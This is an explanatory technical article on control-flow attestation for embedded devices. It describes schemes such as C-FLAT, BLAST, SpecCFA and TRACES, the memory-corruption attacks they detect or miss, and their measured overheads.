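# Control-flow and runtime-state attestation: proving how code ran, beyond which code was loaded

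## What a code hash proves and which attacks it misses

In control-flow attestation, a device produces signed evidence of the path a program took while it ran, so that a remote party can judge whether the program behaved as intended. It extends remote attestation, an older kind of protocol in which the device signs evidence of what software is present on it, usually a cryptographic hash. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file or memory region that changes if even one byte changes. The device is called the prover, and the party that requests and judges the evidence is called the verifier.

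*C-FLAT* (Abera, Asokan and colleagues, 2016) presented the first control-flow attestation scheme, which ran on a Raspberry Pi 2. *Control-Flow Attestation* (Sha, Shepherd and colleagues, 2024) counted 31 proposals. According to *SoK* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024), most of the work concerns small embedded devices.

*RFC 9334*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the Internet Engineering Task Force's (IETF) general architecture for attestation. In one of its examples, a bank's system refuses to transact with a machine not known to be in a good state. In another, a manufacturer's service releases a machine learning model, or the key to decrypt it, only to a device that passes attestation. Both the bank and the manufacturer care about what the device will do with the money or the model, but ordinary attestation identifies the code. Knowing the code is usually enough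 to predict what the device will do, except when an attacker makes genuine code do something its developers never intended.

### One static attestation exchange

Static attestation is signed evidence of which code was loaded. A typical exchange has four steps.

1. The verifier picks a nonce *c*, an unpredictable number for one-time use, and sends it to the prover as a challenge.
2. A protected component on the prover reads the memory that holds the program and computes a measurement, *m* = H(code), where H is a hash function.
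3. The component signs the measurement together with the nonce, *r* = Sig_K(*m*, *c*), with a key *K* that the rest of the device cannot read, and the prover returns *m* and *r*.
4. The verifier checks the signature, checks that *c* is the nonce it sent, and compares *m* with a reference value: the hash of the build it has approved.

Very small chips often merge the middle steps. *Privacy-from-Birth* (2022) describes a microcontroller protocol in which the prover computes a single authenticated integrity check over its memory and the challenge. Larger machines measure in stages. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, the bootloader measures the operating system kernel, and the final evidence contains a measurement for each.

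If every check passes, the signature and the nonce show that a holder of *K* signed after the verifier generated *c*, which rules out the replay of an old report. The match with the reference value shows that the measured bytes were the approved ones. However, the measurement may not be recent. The IETF's *Freshness for Remote Attestation in Cert* (2026) gives the example of a bootloader, where a new nonce forces a new signature but the signed measurement may be old, because it normally changes only when somebody updates the bootloader. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the prover's state can also change immediately after it produces the evidence.

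Better timing would narrow these gaps but would not remove a more basic limit, which is that the approved build may contain a bug. The reference value is the hash of the program as its developers shipped it, so a program shipped with an exploitable flaw still matches. Standards work has so far concentrated on boot time. *Reference Interaction Models for Remote Attestation Procedures* (Birkholz, Eckel and colleagues, 2025) focuses on evidence of boot-time integrity and leaves the details of run-time evidence to others.

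### The root of trust and the trusted execution environment

The exchange works only if the component that collects and signs the evidence still works correctly when an attacker controls the rest of the prover. This component, called the root of trust, is protected hardware or software on the prover. Ammar and colleagues divide its work into measuring the system, storing the secret keys and signing the reports. One chip or module may do all three, or several may share the work.

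In its glossary entry for *roots of trust*, NIST, the US standards institute, writes that they are "inherently trusted" and therefore "must be secure by design". No lower layer produces evidence about them, so the verifier relies on somebody's word, typically a manufacturer's certificate stating that a given key exists only inside a given kind of chip. If the root of trust has a flaw, an attacker may be able to forge any evidence.

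Many schemes place their root of trust in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area whose code and data other software on the machine cannot alter. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) requires a TEE to provide data integrity, data confidentiality and code integrity. ARM's TrustZone and Intel's SGX recur in the attestation literature. TrustZone divides a processor into a normal world and a secure world. C-FLAT runs its measuring component in the secure world, while the program being attested stays in the normal world. SGX lets an application place its sensitive part in an isolated enclave.

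Moving a program into an enclave keeps the operating system out but does not fix flaws in the program. The TEE measures the enclave's initial state, so if an operator tampers with the binary beforehand, the hash will not match the expected one. But the enclave must still accept input from outside. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an enclave has passed static attestation but has a flaw, reachable through its external interface, that lets an attacker redirect its execution at will.

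### A small program and its control-flow graph

Abera and colleagues explain the problem with a program that consults a variable, `auth`, to decide whether a user may run a privileged routine. In outline it is this:

```
N1:  if auth is true
N2:      run the privileged routine
     else
N3:      run the unprivileged routine   (contains a memory error)
```

N1 to N3 are nodes of the program's control-flow graph, which Sha and colleagues write as *G* = (*V*, *E*). Each node in *V* is a basic block, a run of instructions with one entry at its start and one exit at its end. Each edge in *E* is a permitted jump between blocks. A jump out of block *vᵢ* to an address *t* is legitimate if and only if *E* contains an edge (*vᵢ*, *vⱼ*) such that *t* is the starting address of *vⱼ*. For the `auth` program, *E* contains N1→N2, N1→N3 and edges to later code, but no edge from N3 to N2.

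An analyst can derive such a graph from the source code or the binary, or build one by running the program on many inputs and recording the branches it takes. Each execution corresponds to a sequence of connected blocks, which the literature calls a path even when loops repeat some blocks.

### Four ways to depart from the intended behaviour

The memory error in N3 might be a buffer overflow. The routine copies input into a fixed-size buffer without checking the length, so a long input overwrites neighbouring memory. Programs written in C and C++ are prone to this. The overflow is dangerous because neighbouring memory holds both ordinary variables and code pointers, which are stored addresses that determine where the processor continues. The most common target is the return address, where execution jumps when a function finishes.

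In a **code injection** attack, the attacker's input includes machine instructions, which are stored in data memory as a new block, N_X. The overflow also replaces a code pointer with the address of N_X. When N3 finishes, the processor jumps to N_X, which is not in the graph.

**Reused code.** The attacker adds no instructions and only overwrites the code pointer, this time with the address of N2. A user who failed the test at N1 now runs the privileged routine anyway. Both blocks belong to the original program, but its control-flow graph has no edge N3→N2. This is the simplest form of a code-reuse attack, which runs existing pieces of a program in an unintended order. In the best-known variety, return-oriented programming, the attacker chains many short fragments that each end in a return instruction. With enough fragments to choose from, such a chain can perform any computation.

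An attacker can **corrupt a decision** if a flaw lets them write to `auth` before N1 reads it. They change the value from false to true, N1 tests it correctly, and execution follows N1→N2. Every jump is permitted, but the program should not have taken that branch for this user, and the graph contains no information about users. Sha and colleagues call this a semantic gap, since a program can follow legitimate edges throughout and still do something unauthorised. Corrupting the variable that ends a loop works the same way, except that the program makes the wrong number of passes instead of taking the wrong branch.

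**A redirected data pointer.** In the last case, even the sequence of blocks is as expected. Abera and colleagues describe a program that reads from a buffer through a pointer and sends the contents over the network. If that code is in the unprivileged branch N3 and the attacker changes the pointer to the address of a private key, the program still takes the expected path N1→N3, executes the same instructions in the same order, and transmits the key. Sha and colleagues describe a similar case on Linux, where an attacker who can influence the arguments of the call that starts another program can run commands of their choosing while execution still follows the control-flow graph.

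The corrupted decision and the redirected pointer are both data-only attacks, which corrupt variables and leave code addresses alone. (Terminology varies, and Ammar and colleagues count data-only attacks as a branch of code reuse.) In *Non-Control-Data Attacks Are Realistic Threats* (2005), Chen, Xu and colleagues showed that such attacks were practical by using them against real FTP, SSH, Telnet and HTTP servers. Many specialists had thought them rare in practice. Later work made the method systematic. In data-oriented programming, an attacker chains data manipulations into Turing-complete exploits, which are as expressive as return-oriented programming, according to *Exploitation Techniques and Defenses for Data-Oriented Attacks* (2019). The same survey says these attacks are likely to become more appealing as defences make it harder to hijack code pointers.

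| Attack on the `auth` program | Path | Does write-or-execute protection stop it? | Hash of the program's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injected code | N3→N_X, to a block outside the graph | Yes | Changes only if the attacker overwrites the program itself |
| Reused code | N3→N2, along an edge outside the graph | No | Unchanged |
| Corrupted `auth` | N1→N2, permitted but unauthorised | No | Unchanged |
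| Redirected data pointer | N1→N3, exactly as intended | No | Unchanged |

### Why the existing protections leave three cases open

Write-or-execute protection, also called data execution prevention, is a rule that a region of memory may be writable or executable but never both at once. It stops injection in two ways. The attacker can write N_X into data memory, but the processor won't execute it there. The attacker also can't overwrite N2 with new instructions, because the memory that holds N2 is executable and therefore not writable. The rule doesn't stop the other attacks, because they don't need memory that is both writable and executable. Reused code is already executable, and `auth` and the data pointer are in memory that has to be writable for the program to work.

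The rule does not prevent all code injection. Sufficiently privileged code, such as an operating system kernel, can typically switch it off. Some programs also legitimately need to change the permissions on their own code, and an attacker who corrupts only the arguments of that request can get the program to make injected code executable. The rule cannot be enforced in the device memory of NVIDIA GPUs. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) notes that this memory has no execute-permission bit, so data that a program writes there can run as code.

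The hash is computed over the program's instructions. Reusing code, corrupting `auth` and redirecting a pointer all change the stack, the heap or variables but leave the instructions intact. A verifier could therefore repeat the static exchange during the attack and still receive a correct, fresh and properly signed report.

Hashing the data as well would not work for most programs, because data changes constantly in honest runs too. The contents of the stack depend on the input, on how far the program has got and on which function called which, so the verifier would have no reference value to compare against. Control-flow attestation instead records the sequence of jumps, which is easier to check. From this record the verifier can, in principle, detect N3→N2. It can also detect a run that took N1→N2 when nobody had logged in, provided it knows that nobody had. It cannot detect the redirected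 pointer, because that attack follows the same path as an honest run, and Abera and colleagues placed that case outside the scope of their scheme.

### What the schemes assume about the attacker

Nearly all of this research uses the same broad threat model. The attacker chooses the inputs to a program that has memory errors and may also have compromised ordinary software on the device. The hardware and the root of trust are assumed to work correctly, and physical attacks are excluded. Abera and colleagues allow arbitrary malware on the prover but assume write-or-execute protection and a measuring component that software cannot disable or modify. They also keep static attestation alongside the control-flow evidence, because a path through a program is of little use unless the verifier knows which program ran.

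The line between trusted and untrusted software differs from scheme to scheme, which matters when comparing their claims. Pott and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the whole operating system, and they trust the TEE beneath it. Lindenmeier and colleagues trust the operating system, the GPU drivers and NVIDIA's runtime software, and defend only against attacks on the application. Both papers describe their subject as control-flow attestation, but only the first model covers an attacker with administrator rights. Pott and colleagues also exclude side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from traces such as timing, and denial of service, which an attacker who controls the operating system can cause trivially.

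Most schemes also assume that the verifier is honest, that nobody attacks it, and that it has all the computing power and storage it needs. Sha and colleagues found this assumption to be nearly universal in their survey.

Excluding physical attacks is easier to accept when the verifier owns the device and worries about outsiders than when the suspect has the device on their premises. Birkholz and colleagues observe that physical possession allows a number of attacks, and that in many deployments a device's owner must be unable to extract its attestation keys. Whether the owner can extract them depends on how well the chip resists tampering, which better evidence about the program's path does not improve.

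## Hashing the executed path in C-FLAT

C-FLAT follows the same request-and-response pattern as static attestation but changes what the prover signs. The verifier sends a nonce *c*, and the prover returns the signature *r* = Sig_K(*Auth*, *c*), where *Auth* is a fingerprint of the path the program took. Most later schemes follow a similar pattern, according to Sha and colleagues.

C-FLAT sends a hash of the executed path, which stays short however long the run. Abera and colleagues rejected the more obvious design, in which the prover sends a list of every branch's source and destination. Programs branch so often that a small device would have to store a very long list, and the verifier would have to process all of it. Some later schemes do send the full path. The drawback of a hash is that nobody can recover the path from it. The verifier can only compare the hash with values it already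 has or can compute, so it does much of its work before the device runs anything.

### From the program binary to the signed report

Once for each program, the verifier derives the control-flow graph, computes the value that each permitted path would produce, and stores the results in a database. The prover needs neither the graph nor the database, which suits a device with very little memory.

The program must also be changed to record every branch. Abera and colleagues wrote a tool that disassembles the binary, finds each instruction that can redirect execution, and overwrites it with a call to a short assembly routine called a trampoline. Overwriting a direct branch erases its destination, so the tool saves the destinations in a read-only table. The tool doesn't need source code, but the program must keep the processor's link register, which holds return addresses, free of other uses.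 A compiler option can enforce this, but only if it was set when the program was built.

An attested run then goes as follows.

1. The verifier sends the nonce and the name of the code to attest. The prover opens a new measurement and starts that code.
2. At each rewritten branch, the processor enters a trampoline, which finds the original destination. For a direct branch it consults the table. For an indirect branch, whose destination the program computes as it runs, it reads the register that holds the address. For a function return it reads the saved return address.
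3. The trampoline switches the processor into TrustZone's secure world and passes the source and destination to the measurement engine, which serves as the root of trust.
4. The engine adds the step to its running hash. Control goes back to the trampoline, which jumps to the original destination.
5. When the code finishes, the engine signs *Auth* together with the nonce, and the prover sends the report.

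A conditional branch that the program doesn't take never reaches a trampoline, so the engine has to infer it. The engine uses the start of the last recorded block and the source of the next recorded branch, and looks up in the table which conditional branches lie between them.

The trampolines run in the normal world, where the attacker can reach them. Static attestation detects any change to their code, but an attacker might instead hijack a running trampoline and pass the engine a false destination. Abera and colleagues note that the engine can counter this by comparing the recorded destination with the real one before it gives up control.

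### The hash chain on both branches of the `auth` program

For each block the engine computes

*H_i* = H(*H_prev*, *N_i*)

where *N_i* identifies the block, *H_prev* is the previous result (0 at the start) and H is BLAKE2, a fast cryptographic hash function. Suppose that both branches of the `auth` program lead to a common final block, N4. The two permitted paths give these values:

```
N1 → N2 → N4 (privileged)        N1 → N3 → N4 (unprivileged)

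H1   = H(0,  N1)                 H1   = H(0,  N1)
H2   = H(H1, N2)                 H3   = H(H1, N3)
Auth = H(H2, N4)                 Auth = H(H3, N4)
```

Both runs end in the same block, but their final values differ because each result feeds into the next hash. The verifier's database holds only these two values. If an attacker overwrites a code pointer in N3 and sends execution to N2, the engine computes H(H(H(H(0, N1), N3), N2), N4), which matches neither. To avoid detection, the attacker would need a forbidden path that hashes to a permitted value, which a cryptographic hash function makes infeasible to find. If the attacker corrupts `auth` instead, the program takes the privileged path and produces its valid value, so the verifier has reason to suspect an attack only if it knows that nobody had logged in.

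The prototype identifies each block by its start and end addresses, so a jump into the middle of a legitimate block also produces an unknown value. Return-oriented programming often uses such jumps. Addresses work as identifiers only if the program is always at the same place in memory, as it is on many embedded systems. On systems that randomise the memory layout, the prover would also have to report the base address, or the tool would have to embed a label in each block.

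### Loops

A single chain copes badly with loops, since every further pass changes the hash. Take a loop whose body contains a choice:

```
N1:  code before the loop
N2:  while cond_1
N3:      if cond_2
N4:          first path
         else
N5:          second path
N6:      end of the loop body
N7:  code after the loop
```

C-FLAT treats the loop as a program within the program. When execution reaches N2, the engine sets H1 aside and starts a new chain, H2a = H(0, N2). Each pass through the body ends at N6 with one of two digests, H6a if it went through N4 and H6b if it went through N5. The engine counts how often each digest occurs and starts afresh for the next pass. When the loop ends, it resumes the main chain from the value it had set aside, with H2b = H(H1, N2) and then H7 = H(H2b, N7). The main chain comes out the same however often the loop ran, and the record of the loop goes into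 the report beside it:

*Auth* = H7, ⟨H1, {⟨H6a, #H6a⟩, ⟨H6b, #H6b⟩}⟩

Here #H6a is the number of passes that produced H6a. The record includes H1 to mark the stage at which the program entered the loop, because a program may run the same loop at several stages. Nested loops and recursive calls get their own chains in the same way. *Auth* is therefore no longer a single fixed-length hash, and it grows with the number of different paths the program takes inside its loops.

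Suppose this loop can run at most 20 times. With one continuous chain, a run of *k* passes has 2^*k* possible histories, because each pass can go either way. Summing from *k* = 0 to *k* = 20 gives 2^21 − 1 = 2,097,151 histories, each with its own hash. With C-FLAT's counts, a run of *k* passes can produce only *k* + 1 different pairs (none through N4, one through N4, and so on), for a total of 1 + 2 + … + 21 = 231. In practice, the verifier can store just two loop digests and a rule about acceptable counts instead of all 231 pairs.

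The saving comes from discarding the order of the passes. Ten passes through N4 and ten through N5 can occur in 184,756 different orders, all of which produce the same report. A controller that checks a pressure sensor on one path and opens a valve on the other would produce the same report whether it alternated between the two or opened the valve ten times before the first check. *LO-FAT* (2017), a hardware successor, also reports a count per loop path, but it hashes each path when it first appears and so keeps a little more of the order.

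This weakens one of the security claims in the C-FLAT paper. In counterfeit object-oriented programming, an attacker makes a loop call a chain of existing C++ methods. Abera and colleagues say that C-FLAT detects this because it attests the number of passes through the loop and the order of the calls. The claim about order holds when several calls occur within one pass. If each pass makes a single call, C-FLAT would still detect an unexpected method or a wrong number of calls from the counts, but it would miss a harmful reordering of the usual calls.

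### Break statements and function returns

If a `break` replaces the second path in the example, execution jumps from N5 straight to N7 and skips the test at N2, where the loop normally ends. C-FLAT adds the exit to the main chain. After a normal exit, the final value is still H(H2b, N7). After a break, the engine computes H5 = H(H2b, N5) and then H(H5, N7), so the verifier can tell how the loop ended. The unfinished last pass gets its own entry among the loop digests. C-FLAT handles a `goto` that jumps out of a loop the same way.

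Function returns need care because a control-flow graph doesn't record which call a return belongs to. If a program calls function F from A and B, and should continue at A′ after the first call and at B′ after the second, the graph contains edges from F to both A′ and B′. An attacker who calls F from A and returns to B′ therefore follows only permitted edges, and earlier research had shown that such mismatches are enough to build working attacks. C-FLAT's analysis gives each call edge and its matching return edge the same number, so it accepts only A→F→A′ and B→F→B′.

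The matching depends on the quality of the analysis behind it, and the analyst may not know which functions an indirect call can reach. Abera and colleagues propose either observing the targets in test runs or letting any return go to the instruction after the unresolved call. The second option again allows some of the mismatches that the numbering was meant to exclude.

The prover also matches calls with returns as it runs, to keep its loop records accurate. The engine detects the end of a loop when execution reaches the exit block or code stored after it. A function called from inside the loop may well be stored after the exit block, so without this matching the engine would treat each call to it as the end of the loop.

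### The syringe pump

Abera and colleagues tested the scheme on Open Syringe Pump, an open-source medical device design whose controller turns a requested quantity of fluid into motor movements. They ported the controller from an Arduino to a Raspberry Pi 2, where it ran without an operating system. The program has 13,000 instructions, and its graph has 332 edges, of which 20 are loops. They attested the code that sets the quantity or moves the syringe immediately after an input arrives.

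| | Setting the quantity | Moving the syringe |
|---|---|---|
| Longest *Auth* value | 1,527 bytes | 1,179 bytes |
| Times the program entered a loop | 16 | 12 |
| Distinct loop paths | 18 | 14 |
| Share of added time: trampolines | 8.3% | 10.2% |
| Share of added time: switches between worlds | 11.9% | 17.5% |
| Share of added time: measurement algorithm | 79.8% | 72.3% |

For each action, the final hash was the same whatever the quantity, because the quantity only changes how many times one loop runs. Yadav (2026), in *Whole-Program and Non-Bare-Metal Control-Flow Attestation*, ran the same port and found that the loop makes 68 passes for 10 microlitres and 75 for 11. A verifier that knows this relation can roughly infer the dose from the loop count in the report.

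Attestation added 1.2 seconds when the pump dispensed 0.5 ml, 2.4 seconds for 1.0 ml and 4.8 seconds for 2.0 ml. Abera and colleagues report this as an overhead of 0.03% to 0.13%. They divide the added time by an hour, because typical medical flow rates are 0.5 to 2.0 ml per hour. That is a fair way to judge whether a patient would notice the delay, but not how much attestation slows the program.

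Yadav's timings give a rough idea of that. Without attestation, the same program took 1.28 seconds for 0.5 ml and 5.12 seconds for 2 ml. The comparison is loose because those runs were on a Raspberry Pi 3, a newer board, but adding 1.2 seconds to a run of about 1.28 seconds nearly doubles it. The true slowdown of the computation may be larger, because the unattested times rise in exact proportion to the dose, which suggests that the program spends much of its time in deliberate delays between motor steps.

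The added time grew linearly with the number of control-flow events (executed jumps, calls and returns), at about 40 microseconds per event, up to about 60,000 events. Yadav attributes the overhead of such schemes mainly to switches into the secure world, and measured an average of 190 microseconds for a switch and back on the Pi 3. In C-FLAT's own prototype, however, switching took about 5 to 7 microseconds per event, less than a fifth of the added time, while the measurement algorithm took 72 to 80%. Yadav's board ran a full operating system beside the secure world, which probably explains some of the difference. Abera and colleagues expected newer microcontrollers to cut a switch to a few cycles, but by their figures even eliminating the switches would have left more than four-fifths of the overhead.

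At 40 microseconds per event, the overhead depends mainly on how many events a program generates. Yadav counted the events in 15 whole programs from Embench-IOT, a benchmark suite for small connected devices, and found between 2 million and 1.6 billion per program. Without attestation, all of these programs finish in under 35 seconds. From the counts and the time per switch, Yadav estimated that C-FLAT's method would slow most of them down more than a thousandfold.

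Abera and colleagues expected the verifier to request attestation only occasionally, not on every run. Without a request, the overhead on the syringe pump falls by 72 to 80%. Some overhead remains because the rewritten branches stay in the program. An attack confined to an unattested run does not appear in any report. A program that measures time by counting passes through a calibrated loop will also run slow under C-FLAT, so it needs to use a hardware timer instead.

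The second test program, a temperature controller for a soldering iron, was larger, with 70,000 instructions and 1,020 edges, 40 of them loops. C-FLAT attested only the routine that reads the temperature, compares it with the target and adjusts the heat. This added 237 microseconds to each pass through the routine, averaged over 100 runs, and the longest *Auth* value was 490 bytes. The delay is harmless for a device that heats and cools over seconds. But the attested part was so small that the result shows little about how the scheme performs on larger programs.

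### The attacks on the pump

Abera and colleagues built three exploits against the syringe program, using a memory error that they had planted themselves for the first.

That exploit used return-oriented programming. It chained fragments of the existing code to load an argument into a register and jump to the routine that moves the syringe, making the pump dispense unrequested fluid. The chain followed edges outside the control-flow graph and produced an unknown hash. This attack is easy to detect because the verifier only needs to check whether the hash is in its database.

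Another exploit changed the variable that holds the quantity. Every jump was legitimate and the final hash was correct, but the loop count no longer matched the requested dose. The verifier can detect this only if it knows that dose, receives the loop counts in the report, and checks them. The later scheme by Pott and colleagues accepts any number of loop passes, so the altered dose would look valid.

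The last attack targeted the keypad. When a user presses a key, the keypad produces an analogue value, and the program searches a table of ranges to find the matching key. The attack altered the ranges so that the program falsely registered a press of the key that moves the syringe. C-FLAT's report includes the number of passes through the search loop, which shows which key the program matched. But a genuine press of that key would produce the same count, so the verifier can identify an attack only if it has some independent reason to believe that nobody touched the keypad.

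### Where the valid measurements came from

In the general design, the verifier works out every permitted path by static analysis. For the prototype, Abera and colleagues instead ran the program on a set of inputs and treated the recorded measurements as the valid ones. This was quick and worked well for the syringe pump, which does only a few things. In a program with rarely used branches, an honest run could take a path that no test had covered, and the verifier could not tell its hash from that of an attack. If the verifier knows the input, it can run its own copy of the program and compare the results, as Yadav notes, but this repeats the prover's work.

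Abera and colleagues presented C-FLAT as a scheme for single-threaded programs on small devices, "not meant for arbitrary complex applications". Exploring all the paths of a general program was an open problem, and the number of valid hashes can grow explosively with the size of the program's control-flow graph. For larger programs, they suggested hashing each subroutine separately and letting the verifier query the device repeatedly during a run, but they had not yet built this.

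## Logging the full path and delivering the log

Most recent schemes send the verifier the path itself instead of a single hash of it. An unknown hash shows that the run was abnormal, but not which jump went wrong or which bug made that jump possible. The verifier can't feasibly recover the path from the hash, because an attack takes execution outside the control-flow graph and could send it almost anywhere in memory.

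### Three formats for the same run

*On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence* (Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) sorts the evidence into three formats and encodes the same short run in each. In that run, a function reaches a conditional branch, does not take it and continues at address e004. It then calls a second function, at f000, through a pointer. The second function returns to e008, and the first returns to its caller at a100.

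```
Single digest    H(a100 ⊕ H(e008 ⊕ H(f000 ⊕ H(e004 ⊕ 0))))

Verbatim log     e004, f000, e008, a100

Mixed form       forward jumps:  0, f000
                 returns:        H(a100 ⊕ H(e008 ⊕ 0))
```

The symbol ⊕ means combining an address with the previous hash. The single digest is a hash chain like C-FLAT's. The verbatim log lists every destination in order. The mixed form lists the forward jumps, with a 0 for the branch not taken, and hashes only the returns. OAT and ARI, two schemes that also attest data, use the mixed form.

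With two-byte addresses and a 32-byte hash, the verbatim log of this run takes 8 bytes and the digest takes 32. After 1,000 control transfers, the log would take 2,000 bytes, while the digest would still take 32.

Suppose an attacker overwrites the first return address, so that execution goes to e100 instead of e008. The third entry in the verbatim log is then e100. The digest shows only a mismatch. From the mixed form, the verifier can tell that some return was wrong but not which one, and it cannot interpret any later forward jumps because it does not know where execution went. Caulfield and colleagues therefore consider the verbatim log the best basis for tracing an attack to its cause.

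### Bits and counters

Verbatim logs get long quickly. In *SpecCFA*, Caulfield, Tyler and De Oliveira Nunes (2024) tested a 518-byte syringe pump program that produces a log of 54,600 bytes, more than a hundred times the program's size. A small device has to shrink such a log or send it in pieces.

The simplest way to shrink the log is to record less for branches with a fixed target. The verifier has the program, so it can look up where a conditional branch leads. The log needs only one bit to record whether the program took the branch, instead of a 32-bit address on a 32-bit chip. Returns and indirect calls still need full addresses, because the program determines their destinations as it runs.

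The log can also save space by storing the address of a loop with no branches inside it once, with a count, because the loop takes the same path on every pass. Unlike C-FLAT's loop counts, this loses no information about order. *TRACES* (Caulfield, Joia Neto and colleagues, 2024) used such counters on a microcontroller, and the savings varied widely between programs. An ultrasonic sensor program made 1,015 transfers, which would fill 4,060 bytes at four bytes each, but its log took 56 bytes. The syringe pump's log shrank by a little under half. The logs of a GPS program and three benchmark programs did not shrink, probably because their loops contain branches.

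The counters also save time, since the program enters the secure world once per simple loop instead of once per iteration. Where they don't apply, recording adds a lot of run time. Instrumentation raised the run time from 0.8 to 1.8 milliseconds for the syringe pump task and from 0.6 to 13.4 milliseconds for an array-search benchmark.

### Numbering whole paths in BLAST

Yadav and Ganapathy (2023), in *Whole-Program Control-Flow Path Attestation*, reduce an entire route through a function to one number. Their scheme, BLAST, uses an algorithm by Ball and Larus that comes from program profiling. If a function has no loops and *N* possible routes, the algorithm gives each edge of its control-flow graph a value, chosen so that the values along each route add up to a different number from 0 to *N* − 1. For a function with seven blocks and four routes, the result looks like this:

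```
Edge values:  B4→B6 adds 1,  B2→B6 adds 2,  B1→B3 adds 3,  all others add 0

B1→B2→B4→B5→B7    0
B1→B2→B4→B6→B7    1
B1→B2→B6→B7       2
B1→B3→B7          3
```

The algorithm works backwards from the exit and counts the routes from each block to the end. Where a block has several outgoing edges, the first adds 0, and each later edge adds the total number of routes through the earlier ones. B4 has one route through B5, so its edge to B6 adds 1. B2 has two routes through B4, so its edge to B6 adds 2. B1 has three routes through B2, so its edge to B3 adds 3.

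The program keeps the running total in a reserved processor register and writes it to the log when the function ends. It also writes an entry each time the function calls another function or a loop starts over.

BLAST keeps the log in the program's own memory, so the program can add an entry with an ordinary write instead of switching into the secure world. Extra instructions in the program prevent its other writes from reaching the log. The log has two halves, each followed by a write-protected page. When the program fills one half and tries to write to the page after it, the hardware raises a fault. The secure world then takes over the full half while the program continues logging in the other. Before sending the log, BLAST can compress it into a grammar, a set of rules from which the verifier can rebuild the exact path.

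BLAST added an average of 67% to the run time of whole programs from the Embench-IOT suite on a Raspberry Pi 3 Model B+. Yadav estimated that C-FLAT's method would slow most of these programs by a factor of a thousand or more.

The effect on the number of log entries is less consistent. By Yadav and Ganapathy's event counts, BLAST writes about 282 million entries for a program that counts primes, while logging every conditional branch and return would take 880 million. For a checksum program that makes a function call on nearly every loop pass, BLAST writes about 523 million entries and the simpler method 349 million, so most of the speed-up in that case must come from avoiding the switches. The later scheme Enola was partly a response to log size, and *Enola* (2025) lists BLAST among the approaches that still have to transmit large volumes of data.

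### Predicting the path in SpecCFA and RESPEC-CFA

SpecCFA lets the verifier tailor the log's compression to a particular program, whereas the methods so far treat all programs alike. The verifier picks sub-paths that are likely to occur often and sends them to the prover with the attestation request. If it assigns the symbol 1 to the sequence A, B, D, G, the root of trust replaces those four destinations with a 1 whenever they appear in a row in that order, and it counts immediate repeats. The verifier expands the symbols when it receives the log. Paths that it did not select, including those of attacks, stay in the log in full.

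An attacker who could edit the list of predictions could make a malicious path appear as a harmless symbol. The root of trust therefore accepts the list only in an authenticated request and stores it where the program cannot write. The verifier can choose the predicted sub-paths by hand, by analysing the code or from earlier logs. In Caulfield and colleagues' tests, selections based on earlier logs generally matched or beat manual ones, while those based on code analysis did worst.

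*Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (Tyler, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) presents RESPEC-CFA, which shrinks individual log entries. A small device's code sits close together in memory, so successive addresses tend to start with the same digits. Once the log contains the prefix 0824, the address 08246188 is recorded as 6188. When the prefix changes, a marker and the new prefix must be added to the log. The four-step run above changes prefix at every step, so with one-byte prefixes its log would grow from 8 bytes to 12.

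The prover compresses what remains of the log with Huffman coding, which gives frequent values short codes and rare values long ones. Computing a good set of codes is too much work for a microcontroller, so the verifier computes them from earlier logs and sends the prover a table of 737 to 1,000 bytes.

| Method | Reduction in log size | Run-time cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecCFA, one sub-path | 97.5–97.9% (ultrasonic sensor), 92.2–93.3% (syringe pump) | Average time per log entry rises from 4.4 to 7.6 microseconds; none in the custom-hardware version | Sensor and input-device programs on a NUCLEO-L552ZE-Q board (Arm) and a Basys3 board (custom hardware) |
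| SpecCFA, eight sub-paths | Further savings, largest for less repetitive programs | 20.8 microseconds per entry; none in the custom-hardware version | As above |
| RESPEC-CFA | 68.7–90.1% | Grows with the length of the Huffman codes and with frequent prefix changes | The same six programs on the NUCLEO board |
| RESPEC-CFA with SpecCFA | 91.5–99.7% | In the worst case, the first sub-path adds about 9 microseconds per entry and each further one 2.2, before RESPEC-CFA's own steps | As above |

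SpecCFA spends extra time on each log entry but usually saves more time overall, because a shorter log takes less time to sign and send. With two sub-paths and 256 bytes of log memory, the prover's total run time fell by about 81–95% for the three most repetitive programs and by 13–47% for the other three.

These results come from predictable programs. Tyler and colleagues built their Huffman tables from earlier logs of the same programs they tested, and a device whose inputs vary more from run to run would probably save less. RESPEC-CFA saves little or nothing on the first run, when there is no earlier log from which to build the tables.

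### Making a compromised device report

In ordinary control-flow attestation, malware cannot forge the log, but it can prevent the device from sending the log. The verifier will distrust a device that does not respond, but it still won't have the record that would show how the attacker got in.

Runtime auditing is control-flow attestation with a guarantee that the evidence reaches the verifier even from a compromised device. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2023), in *ACFA*, presented the first such design. They extended openMSP430, an open-source version of a very simple Texas Instruments microcontroller, with circuits that log every transfer of control and can take the processor away from the running program. This happens when any of these conditions occurs:

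- a timer expires
- the memory reserved for the log is full
- the attested code finishes, or the device starts up or resets

Each condition triggers an interrupt that software cannot disable. This signal makes the processor stop its current task, and a round of auditing follows.

1. Trusted code, built partly from formally verified components, computes an authentication code over the program memory, the log and the verifier's latest challenge.
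2. It sends the report and waits, repeating the transmission if no answer comes.
3. The verifier checks the reported path and sends an authenticated reply with its decision and a new challenge.
4. If the verifier approves, the program resumes where it stopped and can reuse the log memory. If not, the trusted code carries out a remedy, such as shutting the device down, erasing its memory or updating its software.

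A hijacked program could loop forever to avoid finishing, but then the timer expires or the log fills up. If the program tries to overwrite the log or interrupt the trusted code, the hardware resets the device, which then runs the trusted code first.

ACFA needs a new chip, but TRACES provides the same guarantee on an existing one, an Arm Cortex-M33 with TrustZone. The secure world controls the timer, checks after every entry whether the log is full, and regains control when the program ends. Caulfield and colleagues tested TRACES with a sensor program that has a buffer overflow. Their attack changes a return address so that the program keeps reading its input and never takes a measurement. A scheme that reports only when the program finishes would never send a log, whereas TRACES delivers one that contains the false return address.

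Hijacked code can still run between one trigger and the next. In TRACES, the operator can shorten this attack window with a smaller log memory or a shorter timer, but either change causes more interruptions.

### Waiting for the verifier

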